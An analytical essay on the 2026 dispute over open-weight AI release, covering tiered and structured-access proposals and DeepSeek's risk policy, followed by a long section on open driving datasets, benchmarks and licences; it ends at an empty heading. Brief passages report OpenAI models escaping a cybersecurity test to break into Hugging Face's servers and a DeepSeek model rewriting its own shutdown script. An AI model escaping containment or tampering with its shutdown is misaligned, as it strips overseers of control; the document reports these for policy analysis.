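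Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He also agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response to improper distillation. He rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wants to settle such questions case by case, through testing.

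The defenders' side can point to the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that it began when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The attack therefore came from closed models, while an open-weight model, the Chinese GLM 5.2, helped the investigators. This is a single case in cybersecurity, and Amodei's argument is strongest in biology, where nobody can install a fix overnight.

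The same tests could still be harder for open models to pass. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, includes options for a government agency to act against a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. A closed model might pass because its developer filters requests and watches for misuse, but a realistic test of an open model has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Two models with the same dangerous ability could therefore get different results, and the rule would in practice keep the most capable open models off the market. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio.

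Another difficulty is that the framework would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary.

By November, Amodei wanted restraint inside companies as well. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes his proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Under his proposal, authorities could also stop training when a model's safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Anthropic planned to try a wait of only 14 days. It had also delayed the initial training of its next leading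 model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better.

### The charge of commercial self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public in July 2026, so its critics suspected a commercial motive. According to Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Zuckerberg warned of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

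Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", and that it would do nothing about the dangers he fears. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants a ban, but it doesn't fully answer the suspicion that Anthropic wants protection from competitors, because chip controls and action against distillation would hold back many of the same companies. In October, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei said that distillation was no serious commercial threat to Anthropic. He worried more that a copied model would inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards, though outsiders cannot easily check either statement.

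The company's sacrifices are better evidence. The same report says Anthropic planned to make Mythos widely available in February 2026 but held it back for four months to build protections against misuse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a longer list of sacrifices that Amodei gave in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. The list includes strict filtering of biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices.

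Calvin's own list provides evidence to the contrary, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz also criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI. The record is hard to explain if safety is only a pretext, but it suggests that Anthropic will accept limited sacrifices while it keeps racing, as Bostrom expected even a careful developer to do.

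### What restraint depends on

The race argument works only if the leading developer is more careful than its competitors and uses its lead to improve safety. Anthropic's delays show that this can happen, but they were voluntary, and another leader might use the time to sell more. The argument also requires secrecy to preserve the lead, which theft, distillation and independent discovery all shorten. A lead of a few months is valuable only if companies and governments use the time to repair software or prepare defences.

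The misuse argument for keeping a model closed holds only if releasing the weights would add serious risk and tests can reveal that risk beforehand, including abilities that someone could add by fine-tuning. The closed service must also stop people who would have misused open weights, without turning away too many defenders. Finally, closed developers must keep control of their own systems, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

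Finally, keeping models closed must not create a danger as great as the one it prevents. Amodei himself doubts that society can safely leave very capable AI entirely to companies or to governments, and he wants checks on both. Unless those checks work, closing the best models gives a few companies the kind of power that many safety advocates feared in 2016.

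## The case for deciding each release by tests and shared rules

Some researchers think access to each model should depend on tests of what it can do, rather than on a general choice between open and closed. Both sides of the 2026 dispute accept parts of this view. Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed the open letter, wrote in a joint paper that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk" (quoted in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

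### Solaiman's gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access, based on how developers released models between 2018 and 2022 that generate text, images and other media.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use smaller or limited versions while the developer looks for harm | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
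| Hosted | Enter requests and see the results | Midjourney |
| Cloud or programming interface | Build software on the model and sometimes fine-tune it, under the developer's watch | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model, and disable its filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Do all of that, and study or reuse the training data and code | BLOOM |

Between fully closed and fully open release, a developer can give access to everyone or only to approved users. Approval works best when the developer runs the model, because the developer can later revoke access. But a researcher who has the weights can send them to a colleague. A staged release can fail in the same way. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

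Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control, so Solaiman recommends no single level for every model. She also considers it infeasible to wait for long-term evidence of a powerful, high-risk system's consequences. The open letter's standard of demonstrated harm comes close to requiring that wait. But a developer can use the gradient only to see what an option such as hosted access permits, not to decide whether the next model should get it. Solaiman acknowledged that enforcing responsible release requires a definition of it, which the field did not have.

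### Shevlane's structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for the middle of this range. A trained model is both information, which people can copy and change, and a tool, which people can use. A developer who publishes the weights gives people both. With structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information needed to alter or rebuild it.

Shevlane's example of the alternative is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use the model for anything, so withholding the code could not block bad uses while allowing good ones.

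Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from evading those rules by retraining or copying the model. Some research can still be done remotely. For instance, an outside scientist could upload a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and send back the results.

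A developer that runs the model can also see how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts. The company could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

The approach works less well when the model has to run on the user's own hardware. A self-driving car cannot rely on a constant connection, so its developer has to fall back on measures such as encrypted weights or hardware that is hard to open.

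Critics object that structured access puts developers in charge of everyone else. Like Seger and colleagues, Shevlane replies that an outside body could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model gives people no say over how others use it. He adds that wide availability does not always help the weak. If anyone can buy handcuffs, the police gain most, because they have the legal authority to arrest people. But until a public body sets the rules, structured access leaves the decisions with a company that may profit from selling access.

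### The tiered proposal in *Beyond the Binary*

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels tried to turn these ideas into a rule for the most advanced models. They proposed that openness should be proportionate to demonstrated safety. They finished the paper in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026.

They want evaluators to test models against specific threats, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. One method they recommend is the safety case, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety, presents the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The result would determine the kind of release:

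- If the model is low-risk under a credible standard, the developer publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues think many existing models may qualify.
- If it exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers may download it. The precedents are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and health data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of their hands.
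- If there is no safe way to release the model, the developer does not release it.

Vetted downloads have the weakness Solaiman identified, since one leak turns them into an open release.

Several groups would share the work of deciding. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, would develop thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Developers would apply them before release, and governments would turn them into policy and enforce it. Özcan and colleagues would prefer a formal international standard, but they expect setting one to take too long. They do not give numerical thresholds.

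Their account of practice in mid-2025 shows why they wanted a common rule. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an update that May, DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no shared standard required DeepSeek to check. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

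*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes a more careful release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Published tests remained rare in China a year later. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31.

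### DeepSeek's version

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a tiered policy of its own. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
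|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against red lines, reduce it, and get an ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Also document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that approval for DeepSeek's online service does not count as approval to publish the weights. DeepSeek will also test every candidate for open release without the safety filters that run on its servers. Shortly before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time when the filters were off and 12% of the time when they were on.

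Because the tiers measure marginal risk, an L2 model becomes an L1 model as soon as a rival publishes stronger weights, even though the model itself hasn't changed. One careless developer can therefore weaken the standard everyone else has to meet. The red lines are meant to be a fixed limit. DeepSeek says they are based mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is only beginning.

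### Three releases under a tiered scheme

A labelled driving dataset has no dangerous capabilities to test for. Privacy is harder to settle, because the cameras record people who never agreed to appear. Solaiman lists consent and privacy among the reasons to withhold data. A publisher could blur faces and number plates or, as UK Biobank does with its data, give the raw footage only to vetted researchers.

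An image backbone, a pretrained network that other vision systems build on, is also usually safe to publish, especially when similar ones are already available. Facial recognition is the difficult case. Shevlane notes that Google's cloud service recognised only certain celebrities and limited who could use the feature, but someone with a suitable backbone could fine-tune it to recognise other people. By Shevlane's handcuffs argument, employers and police forces with cameras would gain more from this than the people they watch.

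Surveillance is not one of DeepSeek's four risk areas, and withholding one more pretrained image model would hardly prevent it. It seems better to regulate how these models are used, as some American cities did when they banned police from using facial recognition.

The scheme is much less decisive for a frontier language model. Publishing a model adds little risk if it is weaker in every risk area than what people can already download. But Moonshot says Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall while beating some of them at particular tasks. A model like that could be L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks, and the L3 result would govern its release. Applying the scheme would then require deciding how much help with an attack is too much and how wide the safety margin has to be, and there is no agreement on either.

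Experts disagree even within one field. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on biology, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and treated general models as a possible future concern, while RAND warned that general models were fast approaching expert level. A regulator might keep watching or act at once, depending on which report it relied on.

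Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes the decision depend on society's defences as well. The company, which publishes the Inkling language models, asks whether organisations can patch their systems and catch attacks in progress. Once they can, a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe to publish. This is sensible, but it gives developers and regulators one more thing to agree on. The company's rule of choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" also settles little until developers and regulators agree how much evidence is enough.

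### Objections to capability thresholds

Thresholds go out of date quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A slow standards body could finish its work after the models it studied were obsolete.

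One remedy is to define thresholds by the harm a model could help cause, such as whether it lets a novice complete a specified attack, and to review them often. Overly cautious decisions are easier to correct than overly permissive ones, because a developer can later publish what it withheld. But caution has a drawback for defenders. Thinking Machines Lab warns that the stages of a release must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

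Tests can also miss problems that appear only after later fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues warn that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often don't detect the change.

Developers can attack their own models before releasing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Inkling to find out how much harm it could do, and had four outside organisations test the model. The lab concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Testing a model with the server's filters removed, as DeepSeek plans to do, is less rigorous because an attacker can also retrain the weights.

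The most serious objection to relying on tests is probably that even a good worst-case study only finds what current methods can bring out, and the weights will still be available when better methods arrive. This justifies demanding a wide safety margin, but it hardly justifies giving up on testing, since a developer that does not test knows even less about the risks.

Cost is a more manageable problem. Large companies can afford specialist testers and monitored services, but a university group may not. Shevlane acknowledged that the infrastructure for structured access might be too burdensome for many academic labs, and suggested a shared hub that would host their models and employ experts to decide who could use them. A threshold also exempts most small developers from the expensive tests, and a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay to test it. The difficult case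 is a small group that cheaply fine-tunes somebody else's powerful model and makes it more dangerous. A shared hub would help such a group, but the hub would have a great deal of power over access.

Finally, a developer that tests its own models has an interest in passing them. DeepSeek's committee will have at least seven members from teams including management, product and operations, and the company may invite outside experts if it sees a need. DeepSeek promises to keep its evaluation and release teams separate and to explain in the documentation each decision to publish, but it does not promise to publish its full safety analyses. 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

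Companies sometimes decide against releasing their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders can't tell from one such decision how many other decisions went the opposite way. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that the experts it surveyed considered external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency key to reducing large-scale risks.

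Developers may need a reason to accept outside evaluation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American labs protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Because the labs would have a schedule to meet, the evaluators would need the power to delay a release.

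## What open driving datasets spread and where they stop

People have been downloading driving datasets since 2012, so there is a long record of how they used them. Supporters of open release expect people who download data to learn to build their own systems, and researchers clearly did. There is much less evidence that open data helped more companies build self-driving systems, and even less that it made any car safer.

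### From a car full of sensors to a ranking

In 2011, groups working on computer vision for cars used different data, scores and methods of comparison. Andreas Geiger, KITTI's lead author, recalls in Social Science Space's *A Milestone Dataset on the Road to Self-Driving Cars Proves Highly Popular* (2024) that nobody could compare methods fairly to tell which was best. KITTI gave everyone the same test, and later datasets have mostly followed the same steps.

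Making a driving dataset starts with recording. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012), describe a station wagon with four video cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning unit accurate to within 5 centimetres under open sky. The team hung checkerboards on its garage walls and used the corners of the squares to work out the cameras' positions relative to one another.

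The sensors also have to be synchronised. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres a second, so if its camera fires a tenth of a second after the lidar, a parked car appears about 1.4 metres from where the lidar measured it. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) solved this by triggering each camera as the lidar beam swept across the centre of its view. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Waymo's cameras and lidar were almost always synchronised to within 7 milliseconds, or about 10 centimetres of travel at the same speed.

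Next, the team chooses what to keep, because most driving is uneventful. The nuScenes team picked 1,000 scenes by hand, favouring busy junctions, roadworks, ambulances and jaywalkers.

People then label the scenes. KITTI's annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around cars and pedestrians in the laser data and marked how much of each was hidden. NuScenes annotators labelled two moments in every second, and Waymo's labelled ten. That is the main reason Waymo's first release had about 12 million boxes and nuScenes had 1.4 million, although both had recorded about the same number of hours. Boxes around the same object are linked from one moment to the next, so researchers can also test whether a model can track a cyclist through traffic.

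The organisers then split the scenes into sets for training, checking progress and final testing. Sun and colleagues used 798, 202 and 150 scenes respectively. A careless split makes the test unreliable, because a model can score well by remembering a street it saw in training. KITTI's team kept all images from a sequence in the same set. Two drives can still pass the same junction, so *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating the sets by geographic distance. Waymo took its test scenes from an area that the training scenes did not cover.

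Organisers keep the test labels on their own server and also limit submissions, because a team could otherwise upload hundreds of slightly different sets of predictions and keep whichever happened to score best. According to the KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite website, the organisers imposed a 72-hour wait between submissions in June 2012, three months after opening, and later a maximum of three a month. Waymo (2025) allowed three or six test submissions every 30 days in its 2025 challenges, depending on the task.

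Finally, the server ranks the results. KITTI's ranking of April 2012 listed ten programs that estimated distance from a pair of cameras. The best got 4.7% of the visible pixels wrong and the worst 33.5%. Geiger and colleagues found that methods with high rankings on an older set of laboratory images often did worse than average on real streets. That month the organisers added links from the rankings to the papers behind the methods, so anyone could see which methods ranked highest and read how they worked. Other groups can learn from each good entry, and this is probably the most important way a driving dataset spreads a technique.

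### Four datasets

| Dataset | Size | Places | Main tasks | Commercial use under the free licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | 22 sequences, about 1.5 hours | Karlsruhe and its surroundings | Estimating distance and motion, locating the car, detecting and tracking objects | No |
| nuScenes (2019) | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours | Boston and Singapore | Detecting and tracking objects, predicting their paths | No |
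| Waymo Open Dataset (2019 onwards) | 2,030 perception segments, about 11 hours; 103,354 motion segments, 574 hours | Motion data from six American cities | Detection, tracking, predicting movement, driving from camera images | No |
| NVIDIA Physical AI (2025) | 310,895 clips, 1,727 hours | The United States and 24 EU countries | Training complete driving systems, reconstructing scenes for simulators | Yes, to develop vehicles with NVIDIA technology |

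KITTI's annotators labelled objects only in front of the car. The nuScenes cars carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, together covering all 360 degrees around the car. About a fifth of the labelled moments were recorded in rain and an eighth at night. The dataset also includes maps and detailed descriptions of what people and vehicles were doing, such as whether a pedestrian was sitting or standing.

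Waymo's dataset mainly added scale. Sun and colleagues calculated that its cars had covered 76 square kilometres of distinct territory, compared with 5 for nuScenes. They also found a pronounced gap between places, so a system trained in one city may do noticeably worse in another, even within the same country. Waymo later added the much larger motion dataset, which records how road users move around one another at junctions and merges. It drew the boxes around road users in this dataset with a model trained on the earlier, human-labelled data.

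NVIDIA went further in the same direction and supplied machine-made labels for its clips. Schwarzkopf and colleagues describe a growing division between huge, automatically labeled datasets, which are good for training, and small, carefully checked ones, which are good for testing. Careful checking matters more for testing because a small error that may do little harm in a million training labels can put the wrong method first in a test.

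The 25 countries in NVIDIA's dataset are the United States, which supplied half of the clips, and 24 members of the European Union. The dataset has nothing on how a car copes with traffic in cities such as Lagos or Jakarta.

### What the licences allow

KITTI and nuScenes both use Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use and require anyone who shares an altered version to do so on the same terms. Argoverse's *Terms and Conditions* apply the same kind of licence to its data. Motional, which produces nuScenes, sells commercial licences for it and offers nuPlan, its dataset for planning a car's route through traffic, on similar terms. Torc's *Commercial Use Policy*, for a dataset recorded from trucks, lists self-driving companies among the users who must buy a licence.

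Waymo advises people not to consider its dataset licence an open-source licence. Nobody may use the data, or any model trained on it, to operate a vehicle or help operate one. Researchers may publish models trained on the data, but they must pass the same restrictions on to everyone who downloads those models. Users also promise not to sue Waymo over any patent or other right in work they developed with the dataset. If a university group uses the data to invent a better detector, for example, Waymo can use the invention without being sued by that group, but the promise doesn't cover rival carmakers.

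NVIDIA's licence is the only one of the four that allows commercial work without a separate agreement, but companies may use the clips only for their own development of self-driving or driver-assistance systems "using NVIDIA technology". They may not redistribute the data, and they must delete it if NVIDIA asks. The agreement expires after 12 months. It forbids derivative works but does not specify whether a trained model counts as one.

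It classes benchmark results as confidential information. Read literally, that would prohibit researchers from publishing their scores, though NVIDIA promotes the dataset for research and people do publish results.

NVIDIA's *CASCADE* (2026) adds human annotations of cause and effect to 2,066 of the same clips, recording, for example, that the car slowed because a light turned yellow. NVIDIA approves each user individually and restricts these labels to non-commercial research, so a carmaker can develop a product with the video but not with the labels.

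Non-commercial terms do much less to stop a company from learning the methods. Its engineers can read the winning paper, write their own version of the method and train it on their own recordings. Because training requires recordings, this mainly benefits companies that already have cars on the road or can afford to put them there.

### A good score can hide a crash

Early benchmarks tested how well a model could identify what was in a scene. Many newer ones measure how well it plans where the car should go, usually by comparing its planned path with the one a human driver took.

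Suppose a model proposes several paths and the recording gives the car's true position at *T* moments. For each proposed path *k*, the average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted positions *p̂* and the true positions *p*:

ADE(*k*) = (1/*T*) × Σ ‖*p̂*(*k*, *t*) − *p*(*t*)‖

The minADE score is the smallest of these averages. For example, suppose there are two proposed paths, each compared with the true positions at three moments. The first misses by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres, an average of 0.5. The second misses by 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 metres, an average of 1.0. The minADE is therefore 0.5 metres.

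The model gets that score even if it would have chosen the second path. Allowing several attempts is reasonable for predicting what other people will do, because nobody can know whether the car ahead will turn. But a self-driving car can follow only one path, and minADE does not test whether it picks the right one.

NVIDIA reports a minADE of 0.911 metres for its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super. This is the error of the best of six proposed paths over 6.4 seconds, averaged over 1,434 difficult samples. An error of 0.9 metres is harmless on an empty road and could be fatal beside a cyclist, but it affects the score equally in both cases.

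It can also penalize good driving. Pulling out early and pulling out late to pass a parked van may both be safe, but only one matches the recording. Schwarzkopf and colleagues raise this objection, and a dataset from their group uses a score that accepts more than one manoeuvre.

Beyond the problems with averaging and choosing the best path, the test replays a recording that the model cannot change. If the model plans a move into the next lane, the car already there continues along its recorded path. At the next sample, the test puts the model back where the human driver was, so its mistakes never accumulate.

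A closed-loop simulation moves the car to where the model steered it, generates what the cameras would see from there, and runs the model again on that view. A drift of 10 centimetres a second hardly affects the score on a short clip, but after ten seconds the car is a metre out of position. It may then be in a situation that careful human drivers rarely got into, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover. Other drivers may also brake, swerve or fail to notice, if the simulator models their reactions.

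Braking shows the problem well. Most recorded driving is steady, so a model can do well by predicting that the car will keep its current speed. When traffic slows in a recording, the human driver brakes, and the model receives the lower speed at the next sample and predicts from there, so it appears to have reacted to the traffic. In a simulation, no human brakes first, and the model may react too late or hit the car in front.

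NVIDIA ran Alpamayo 2 Super through 913 reconstructed scenes in its own simulator, AlpaSim, and found collisions and close encounters that the replay scores had not revealed. Simulators also miss some problems, because their traffic and images are only as realistic as their makers can make them. They are still much better for finding crashes than replay tests, in which a crash has no consequences.

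### Hundreds of datasets, three favourites

A dataset has to be popular to work as a shared test, but popularity also causes problems. Geiger warns that once everybody uses a benchmark, reviewers expect authors to report results on it, and researchers may fit their methods to its peculiarities. He says the field should then move to better datasets, but acknowledges that this is sometimes hard. KITTI's server was still accepting results in September 2026, more than 14 years after it opened.

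In an October survey, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far attention had concentrated. They found more than 26,000 papers that cited at least one of five prominent datasets (KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo's, Cityscapes and BDD100K). They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts and pick out papers that seemed to introduce new recordings from real roads. They then checked its selection by hand and removed simulated data, relabelled versions of older datasets and other derivative work.

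Yoo and colleagues were left with 647 papers published between 2012 and 2026, although an appendix gives the number as 642. The recordings came from nearly 50 countries, across every inhabited continent. But a few datasets received the overwhelming majority of citations, and research was concentrated on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's dataset, which together cover a handful of cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore. China produced the most datasets, but American and German ones dominated the citations. Yoo and colleagues suggest that licences and restricted access may partly explain why researchers elsewhere cite Chinese data less.

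The count of 647 is probably too low. The search missed any dataset whose paper cited none of the five, and the manual check could not recover papers that the language model had wrongly rejected. The researchers admit that citations are a rough measure of use, since people cite datasets they never open and sometimes fail to cite ones they use. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn such a lopsided pattern.

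To test whether ignoring the other datasets does any harm, Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier NVIDIA driving model, on neglected recordings from northern Europe and India, without training it further on either. It misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users and struggled with unpredictable traffic. They also tried SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects in images, which missed emergency vehicles of unfamiliar design and road surfaces in bad weather.

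These selected examples show that the models can fail on such scenes, but not how often they fail or whether they fail less on the famous benchmarks.

In a separate test, researchers asked three models that interpret images and text to name the weather in 800 frames from a European bad-weather dataset. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct recognised dense fog in 96% of daytime frames and 65% of night-time ones. It recognised light fog in 56% of frames by day and 9% at night, when the other two models recognised it in only 4% and 5%.

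Some of the errors may reflect different uses of the weather labels. Of 200 frames labelled clear, the same model described 53 as snowy, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road. The annotators apparently labelled what was falling from the sky, while the model may have described what was on the ground. The test also covered only small models that might help sort driving data, not models driving a car. It is fair evidence that neglected datasets can expose weaknesses, but it only indirectly supports the claim that using them would prevent accidents.

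### Would a shared platform help?

Yoo and colleagues blame the neglect mostly on practical obstacles. A researcher who needs data on foggy roads at night has no good way to search for it. Many small datasets lack the right labels, and download links stop working after the student who maintained them graduates. Formats differ, and so do definitions of a correct detection. KITTI's original object test required a predicted box to overlap the true one by more than half, whereas nuScenes uses the distance between their centres. A researcher testing on both has to do much of the preparation twice.

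Their remedy is a shared platform with four features:

- searchable descriptions of each dataset, including its location, weather, sensors and licence;
- separate credit for recordings and labels, so that one group can record a city and another can annotate it;
- permanent hosting, with users reporting and correcting errors;
- common formats for data and evaluation.

When a model failed on one dataset, contributors would learn what to record next. Yoo and colleagues point to iNaturalist, where volunteers have shared millions of wildlife observations, and to the Event Horizon Telescope, for which nearly 140 institutions agreed on common procedures. They leave open who would run and pay for the platform, how to combine data with incompatible licences, and how to protect people who appear in the recordings.

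The main objection is that none of this is necessary because companies keep releasing larger and harder datasets. Waymo has published a dataset of rare and difficult situations, and NVIDIA's clips cover far more cities than any university could record in. Yoo and colleagues accept that industry could release the data needed if it had the incentive, but they doubt that it does. A robotaxi company has little commercial reason to record rural roads in Southeast Asia. The list of countries NVIDIA covers supports their doubt.

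Volunteers may not fill the gap. Anyone with a phone can photograph a beetle for iNaturalist, but useful driving data may need a car with calibrated cameras and lidar. Before KITTI existed, Geiger spent about a year configuring the vehicle for his doctoral project, and he says his team severely underestimated the remaining work. The platform would probably do more to rescue existing recordings than to produce new ones.

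Another objection is that researchers may ignore most datasets because most are not very good. Yoo and colleagues reply that nobody has a systematic way to tell the bad ones from the merely obscure ones. This is a good reason to build the searchable catalogue first. It would cost little compared with the rest of the plan, and it would show how much of the neglected data is worth saving.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the perspective of dataset makers. They advise small laboratories to relabel or combine existing data and to record more only as a last resort. They expect academics to contribute most through better tests, since academics cannot record as much data as industry.

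### Open weights or an open recipe

Large companies now publish driving models as well as data. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, reports that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 and the code to run it, but not its training recipe or its roughly 80,000 hours of training data. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably selected those hours from more than a million. Outsiders cannot search the training data for the cause of a recurring mistake or retrain the model from scratch.

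In November 2026 KE:SAI published a fully open alternative. Its model has 68 million weights and was trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Training takes less than a day on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The release includes the code, the weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones.

The log is valuable because most of the difficulty lies in stopping the model from taking shortcuts. One shortcut is to maintain the current speed. Another is to steer towards the markers that show the intended route, even when a marker lies off the road. KE:SAI's training therefore has three stages:

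1. The model learns to interpret camera images, without being asked to plan a path.
2. It learns to plan, and gets the car's speed but no route markers. At a fork, where a human might go either way, it learns to commit to one branch. A simpler training method would average the two and aim between them.
3. It gets up to three markers, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. The training program hides each one 91% of the time, so all three are missing in about 75% of the examples (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91), and the model still has to watch the road.

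KE:SAI reports that the finished model beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. With the same weights across six benchmarks, it performed about as well as the best published models trained under similar conditions. It was trained on about 1/44 as many hours of data as Alpamayo 1.

That is an impressive result for open research. But the two systems differ in size, design and training method as well as in data, so the comparison does not show how much the data mattered, or that 1,800 public hours are as good as 80,000 private ones. The Alpamayo models also produce a written explanation with each path, which makes them useful for labelling data and investigating mistakes, while KE:SAI concentrated on driving.

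The six-benchmark comparison is limited to models that only imitate human drivers. It leaves out models that developers improved with further training in simulation. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, so AlpaSim was not an entirely unfamiliar test. The tests were run on computers, so they cannot establish which system would be safer on a road.

The recipe also depends heavily on NVIDIA. About 1,650 of the 1,800 hours come from the Physical AI dataset, which has a 12-month licence and a ban on redistribution. Another 124 or so come from nuPlan, which is free only for academic use. A university can repeat the whole experiment today, but a start-up that wanted to sell the result would need to negotiate with Motional over nuPlan and stay with NVIDIA's technology, or find other data. If NVIDIA withdrew its clips, the code would still be available, but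 most of the training data would not.

NVIDIA has not made Alpamayo 2 Super reproducible in the way KE:SAI's model is, but its OpenMDW-1.1 licence permits commercial use and is much less restrictive than the licences on most driving data. Companies need no further permission from NVIDIA to sell products that run distilled versions. The licence also places no conditions on the model's outputs, so a company can use the model to label its own recordings and keep the results. The weights may be more useful to a carmaker, while KE:SAI's small model is better for a scientist who wants to know why a model drives as it does.

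### What followed from the open data

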